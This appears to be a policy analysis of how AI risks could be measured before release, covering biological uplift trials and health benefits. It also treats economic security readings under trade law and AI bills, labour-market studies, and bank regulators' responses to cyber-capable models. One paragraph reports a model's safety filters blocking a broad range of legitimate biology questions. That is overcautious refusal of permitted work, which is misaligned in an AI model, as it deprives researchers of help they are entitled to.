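Uplift trials provide evidence only on the second input, and that evidence is incomplete. A trial might show that AI makes success 1.4 times as likely. That would raise an attacker's chance by 0.4 percentage points if it was 1 in 100 without AI, but by only 0.004 points if it was 1 in 10,000. Trials with safe tasks cannot measure the chance of completing a whole attack without AI. The laboratory trial, for example, excluded getting materials and setting up a laboratory.

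Estimating how many people will attempt harm is a job for intelligence agencies, which Anthropic acknowledges know more than it does about attackers' plans. The number of deaths depends on the weapon and how well the health system responds. The table shows how large the errors in these estimates could be, which supports Heim and Koessler's view that risk estimates are still too immature to determine which safeguards are needed.

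California's SB 53 avoids most of this arithmetic, because a developer can decide whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" without estimating how many attackers there are. But this also lets two developers with the same evidence reach different conclusions.

The calculation is still useful for comparing evidence. According to METR's post, the laboratory trial surprised most of the forecasters, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. They did not need to agree on the number of attackers or deaths to do so, because a smaller change in the chance of success lowers the estimated risk whatever those numbers are.

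### Health benefits

None of the impact-based definitions weighs the lives a model might save against the harm it might do. Under the FRONTIER Act, benefits would count only in the outside review of the largest developers' precautions. If two models could help an attacker equally, they would be in the same category even if only one of them sped up vaccine research.

AI help in biology could bring substantial benefits. OpenAI's biodefence plan includes giving trusted researchers access to its models and using AI to speed up medical countermeasures, detect threats earlier and improve diagnosis. Moran's *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time* reports on Biomni, a research assistant that developers at Stanford University designed because biomedical discovery was getting slower and more expensive.

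Forecasting the benefits also requires multiplying uncertain numbers: how many research projects use AI, how much it improves their chances of success, and how many people each success helps. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that mathematicians can often check an AI system's answer immediately and at almost no cost, whereas each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

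AI agents also have trouble choosing which test to run. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading agents the records available at 20 decision points in real laboratories and asked them to choose the next step. The best two met about 41 percent of the criteria, which the researchers based on what each laboratory had decided. Short hints improved the choices, which suggests that the agents had much of the knowledge they needed but did not apply it.

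Strong safeguards can reduce the benefits too. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its filters might sometimes block legitimate questions. A year later, Zvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions caused the conversation to be switched from Fable 5 to a weaker model. A biologist can count the blocked questions, but would find it very hard to work out whether blocking them delayed a treatment.

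## Measuring economic security impact in advance: jobs, output and finance

Trials in hacking and biology start from a harm that is easy to picture, such as a break-in or an outbreak. The second interest in the three-part wording, "national economic security", is less specific. The 2001 infrastructure law, the 2023 executive order and Senator Warner's bill all use the phrase without defining it, so an official who wanted to test a model for this risk would first have to decide what to look for.

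### How trade officials judge economic threats

The closest thing to a working definition of economic security comes from trade law. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 (U.S. Code, Title 19) lets the president restrict imports of a good if they threaten to impair national security. It requires officials to recognise that the country's economic welfare and its security are closely related, though it does not use the phrase "national economic security". Officials must consider any substantial unemployment, lost government revenue, and loss of skills or investment that results when imports displace American products.

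The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Effect of Imports of Steel on the National Security* (2018) is a detailed example. The bureau noted that section 232 does not define national security. It kept a 2001 interpretation that covers military needs and also industries "critical to minimum operations of the economy and government". President Clinton's 1998 directive had defined critical infrastructure in almost the same words.

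The bureau found that imports supplied more than 30 percent of the steel Americans used and that employment in the industry had fallen by 35 percent since 2000. Mills were running at about 72 percent of capacity in 2017, and the bureau judged that they needed at least 80 percent to stay financially sound. It recommended tariffs or quotas large enough to bring mills up to that level, such as a 24 percent tariff on all imported steel.

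So an agency can turn a vague phrase about the economy into numbers. But the bureau chose those numbers itself, and its conclusions changed over time. In 2001, it investigated iron ore and semi-finished steel and recommended no action, partly because the imports came from reliable countries. The 2018 investigation covered more products, and the bureau concluded that imports from allies could be a threat.

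The Cato Institute's *Protectionism or National Security* objects that section 232 has no objective definition of national security and gives the president broad discretion to protect domestic industries. The president has since applied section 232 to vehicles, copper and timber, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026). An AI developer could not easily predict what such a loosely defined phrase would cover.

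Trade officials also have far more evidence than an AI evaluator would. The bureau read "threaten to impair" as allowing it to act before any impairment occurred, and a rule on new AI models would need to allow the same. But the bureau had years of data on prices, closures and jobs, and the law allows 270 days for an investigation. Under Warner's bill, the National Security Agency might have as little as 21 days with a new model before its release.

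### Three readings of the phrase

Harm to "national economic security" could mean at least three things. One is damage to financial or other vital systems, such as an attack that stops banks from making payments. This reading best fits the phrase's origin in the 2001 law, which used it to describe the effects of losing infrastructure.

Another possible meaning of an impact on "economic security" is the loss of industrial strength to rivals. In August 2026, the Executive Office of the President's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives Into the United States* said that foreign countries had weakened American producers of polysilicon, a material for chips and solar panels, "eroding our economic and national security". The phrase could also mean mass unemployment, one of the effects that officials must consider under section 232.

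The AI texts support these readings to different degrees.

| | Damage to vital systems | Industrial strength lost to rivals | Mass unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Best supported, because cyberattacks are one of its examples | Possible, because the list of examples is open | Possible, for the same reason |
| Warner's bill | Best supported, because infrastructure operators could test models | Possible | Possible, although Warner deals with jobs in other bills |
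| Latta's amendment | Yes | Only if it involves certain foreign adversaries and threatens national security | No |
| California's SB 53 and similar state laws | Only through casualties or property damage | No | No |
| June 2026 executive order | Only through hacking | No | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Yes, according to one sponsor | Yes | Yes |

The last of these, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, opens by naming risks to "economic competitiveness" and "healthy labor and other markets", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Blumenthal has also mentioned threats to infrastructure. The bill starts from a compute threshold, so these words do not determine which models it covers.

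The reading of "economic security" would help determine which models Sen. Mark Warner's bill covers. The wording does not exclude layoffs, but his wider package suggests that he had vital systems in mind. His office lists the bill under national security and describes two separate bills, one on AI-generated content that could disrupt financial markets and another, with Hawley, to improve the government's measurements of AI's effect on jobs. The Senate text of the frontier AI bill also provides for a voluntary database of safety incidents, which it defines as events that endanger life, health, property or the environment. A cyberattack on a bank could fit that definition, but a gradual fall in hiring could not.

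Which of the three invented models causes most concern depends on what counts as an impact on economic security. If it means damage to vital systems, the obvious concern is Model C, the system of agents that is strong at finding software flaws. If it means unemployment, officials would have more reason to worry about Model A, the large general-purpose model, because it could do office work for millions of people even though it adds no hazardous ability. Model B, the small biology model, would count only indirectly, for example if someone used it to start an outbreak that closed businesses.

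If economic security is read as being about rivals, a foreign model could pose a risk simply by being good and cheap, since it would take customers from American companies. Officials could measure this loss with market shares, as they did for steel. But the harm would depend on who owned the model, and a test of its abilities would give the same result whoever owned it. Restricting a strong American model could even increase this kind of harm by helping its foreign competitors.

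### Benchmarks of professional work

For unemployment, the nearest equivalent to a hacking test is a benchmark of ordinary professional tasks. OpenAI built one called *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. To grade the work, an expert compares two pieces, states which is better and explains why.

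In 2025, experts rated the best AI work as equal to or better than a professional's in about half of the published tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. The leading models then were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and their developers have since replaced them with stronger ones. Evaluators can run such a test before a model's release, so a law could use a score on it as a capability threshold.

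The score does not predict how many people will lose their jobs, because that also depends on demand. Suppose a firm employs 100 people and AI lets each of them do 25 percent more work. If customers want the same amount as before, the firm needs only 80 people. If lower prices raise demand by 25 percent, it still needs 100, and if they raise demand by 50 percent, it needs 120.

Jobs also include work that GDPval doesn't test. The benchmark supplies the instructions and reference files for each task, but an employee often has to find out what the client wants and which files matter. Even if a model matched an expert on every GDPval task, an employer could still need someone to do the rest of the job.

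Output also rises by less than the speedup in any one task. Suppose a program takes 100 hours to release, including 40 hours of coding, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. The total falls to 70 hours, so the same team could release about 43 percent more programs.

### What has happened to young workers

Evidence about actual jobs comes later but measures the harm more directly. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from ADP, an American payroll company. They grouped occupations by how much of the work language models could do, and compared employment in June 2026 with that in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

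The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. However, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

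Several details suggest that AI is at least part of the cause. The gap, which was 15 percent in July 2025, has kept widening. It remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace their own work, while employment has held steady or grown where they mostly use it as an aid. Firms have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed.

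Other details weaken the case for an AI effect. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT. The researchers call their results "early, descriptive indicators" and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that studies using other data and methods have found a range of results. US government records show a similar pattern by workers' age and their industry's exposure to AI. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, mentions other research that found weaker hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain from 2022.

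Even if AI caused the whole American gap, officials would still have to decide whether it was a serious risk to national economic security. A 19 percent shortfall is severe for a graduate looking for work in customer service, but total employment was growing. The size of the gap also depends on the method. On data to July 2025, the simple comparison gave a gap of 15 percent, while an earlier analysis that adjusted for conditions at each firm gave 13 percent, so a legal threshold of 14 percent would have been crossed under the first method but not the second.

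### Why job losses rarely trace to one model

Suppose a company could use any of five similar models to answer customers' questions, and as a result it hires 1,000 fewer people. If the government withdrew one of the models, the company would switch to another and still hire 1,000 fewer people. Each model therefore has no effect on jobs when measured individually, although together they have removed 1,000. A definition based on what a particular model adds would cover none of them, while one that doesn't account for the alternatives would cover all five and every later model of similar quality.

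The available data cannot separate one model's effects from another's either. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes several prominent studies that combine measures of each occupation's exposure to AI, or its use of AI, with employment records. Exposure depends on what language models in general can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to gauge how people use AI in each occupation, but they did not use them to estimate how many jobs Claude had affected.

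Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not has its own problems. Adopters may already have been growing or shrinking for other reasons. Firms may hire fewer people because they expect better models next year, so a model can affect jobs before it exists. By using AI, a firm can also take business from competitors that do not use it, which distorts the comparison.

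Payroll evidence also arrives late. The American gap built up over three and a half years, while developers released many generations of models. By the time payroll records show a change, employers have often moved on to newer models, so a law that relied on this evidence would be classifying products that few people still used.

Trade law avoids this problem because it deals with whole classes of goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not have to show that any one shipment of steel had closed a mill. A government could treat AI the same way and respond to job losses with retraining, wage insurance or a tax on automation. None of these policies requires officials to decide which models are frontier.

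### How bank regulators responded to Mythos

Financial regulators took the cyber threat seriously soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that could take over a simulated company network. In May 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) told banks to fix weaknesses in their technology faster, while American regulators had set no formal expectations (Pape, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, 2026). On July 7, the ECB's head of supervision, Claudia Buch, asked the chief executives of about 110 banks to submit plans by October 31 for dealing with cyber threats from advanced AI (Colliander, *Nya hotet mot bankerna stavas AI och inte kredit*, 2026).

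Other authorities did much the same. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) describes July reports from the Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the EU's financial system. Canada's banking regulator warned the country's largest institutions that advanced models could leave them less time to find and fix flaws. It named Mythos, according to The News International's *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

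These regulators could act without a definition of a frontier model because they supervise banks. A bank that repairs its systems quickly is safer whichever model an attacker uses, even one that no law covers. But supervisors have less influence over the companies that supply a bank's software. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls in December for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies.

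### AI borrowing and financial stability

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, discusses a different danger that has little to do with models' capabilities. It describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The Bank warned that such connections make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.

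The Bank of England expected the biggest cloud companies (hyperscalers) to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount. That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) gives a broader figure of slightly more than $4 trillion, which includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans. The Bank also noted that AI investment had supported global growth and that the British financial system had been resilient so far.

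A fall in AI investment could threaten national economic security in the everyday sense. But definitions like Warner's depend on whether a model performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk, and borrowing money to build a data centre is not a task that a model performs. The borrower could default whether its model was dangerous, harmless or unfinished. Financial regulators can limit this financial risk by examining the debts, and they would learn almost nothing about it from testing the models.

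The Bank's report also states that more sophisticated AI agents and open-weight models have made cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability, and that shared technologies and providers tie financial firms more closely together. If most large banks used the same model to screen payments, a fault in that model could disrupt all of them at once. Investigators could trace the damage to that model, but evaluators could not have measured the risk before release because it would depend on how many banks later adopted the model.

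### What evaluators could test

Hacking is the strongest case for keeping economic harm in a model-by-model definition, because evaluators can test it with a kind of experiment that nobody can run on the labour market. A bank could build a copy of its payment network, and evaluators could have Model C and the best older system attack it with the same tools and budget. If Model C stopped payments in six of ten attempts and the older system in one, that would be evidence that Model C added a real danger. The evaluators could repeat the test to check whether the difference was due to luck.

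After a real attack, the developer of a closed model could also search its records for the attacker's requests, although an open-weight model leaves no such records.

Evaluators would still need a scenario to convert the result into a dollar loss. If the network handles $2 billion of payments a day and an attack stops it for three days, $6 billion of payments are delayed, but most will go through later. If 2 percent of the underlying sales never happen, the loss is $120 million. If the outage also starts a run on the bank, the loss could be many times larger, and evaluators could not predict from any test of the model whether depositors would panic.

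This approach also makes the economic part of the definition overlap with the security part. A model that could shut down a payment network would already qualify under a test of hacking ability, such as the classified one in the June 2026 executive order. Naming economic security separately would matter mainly for choosing which systems to test against and where to set the threshold. A success rate that officials could tolerate against a small retailer's network might be unacceptable against a system that settles payments between banks. The person the Treasury chooses for Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Board could argue for including such systems in the board's evaluations.
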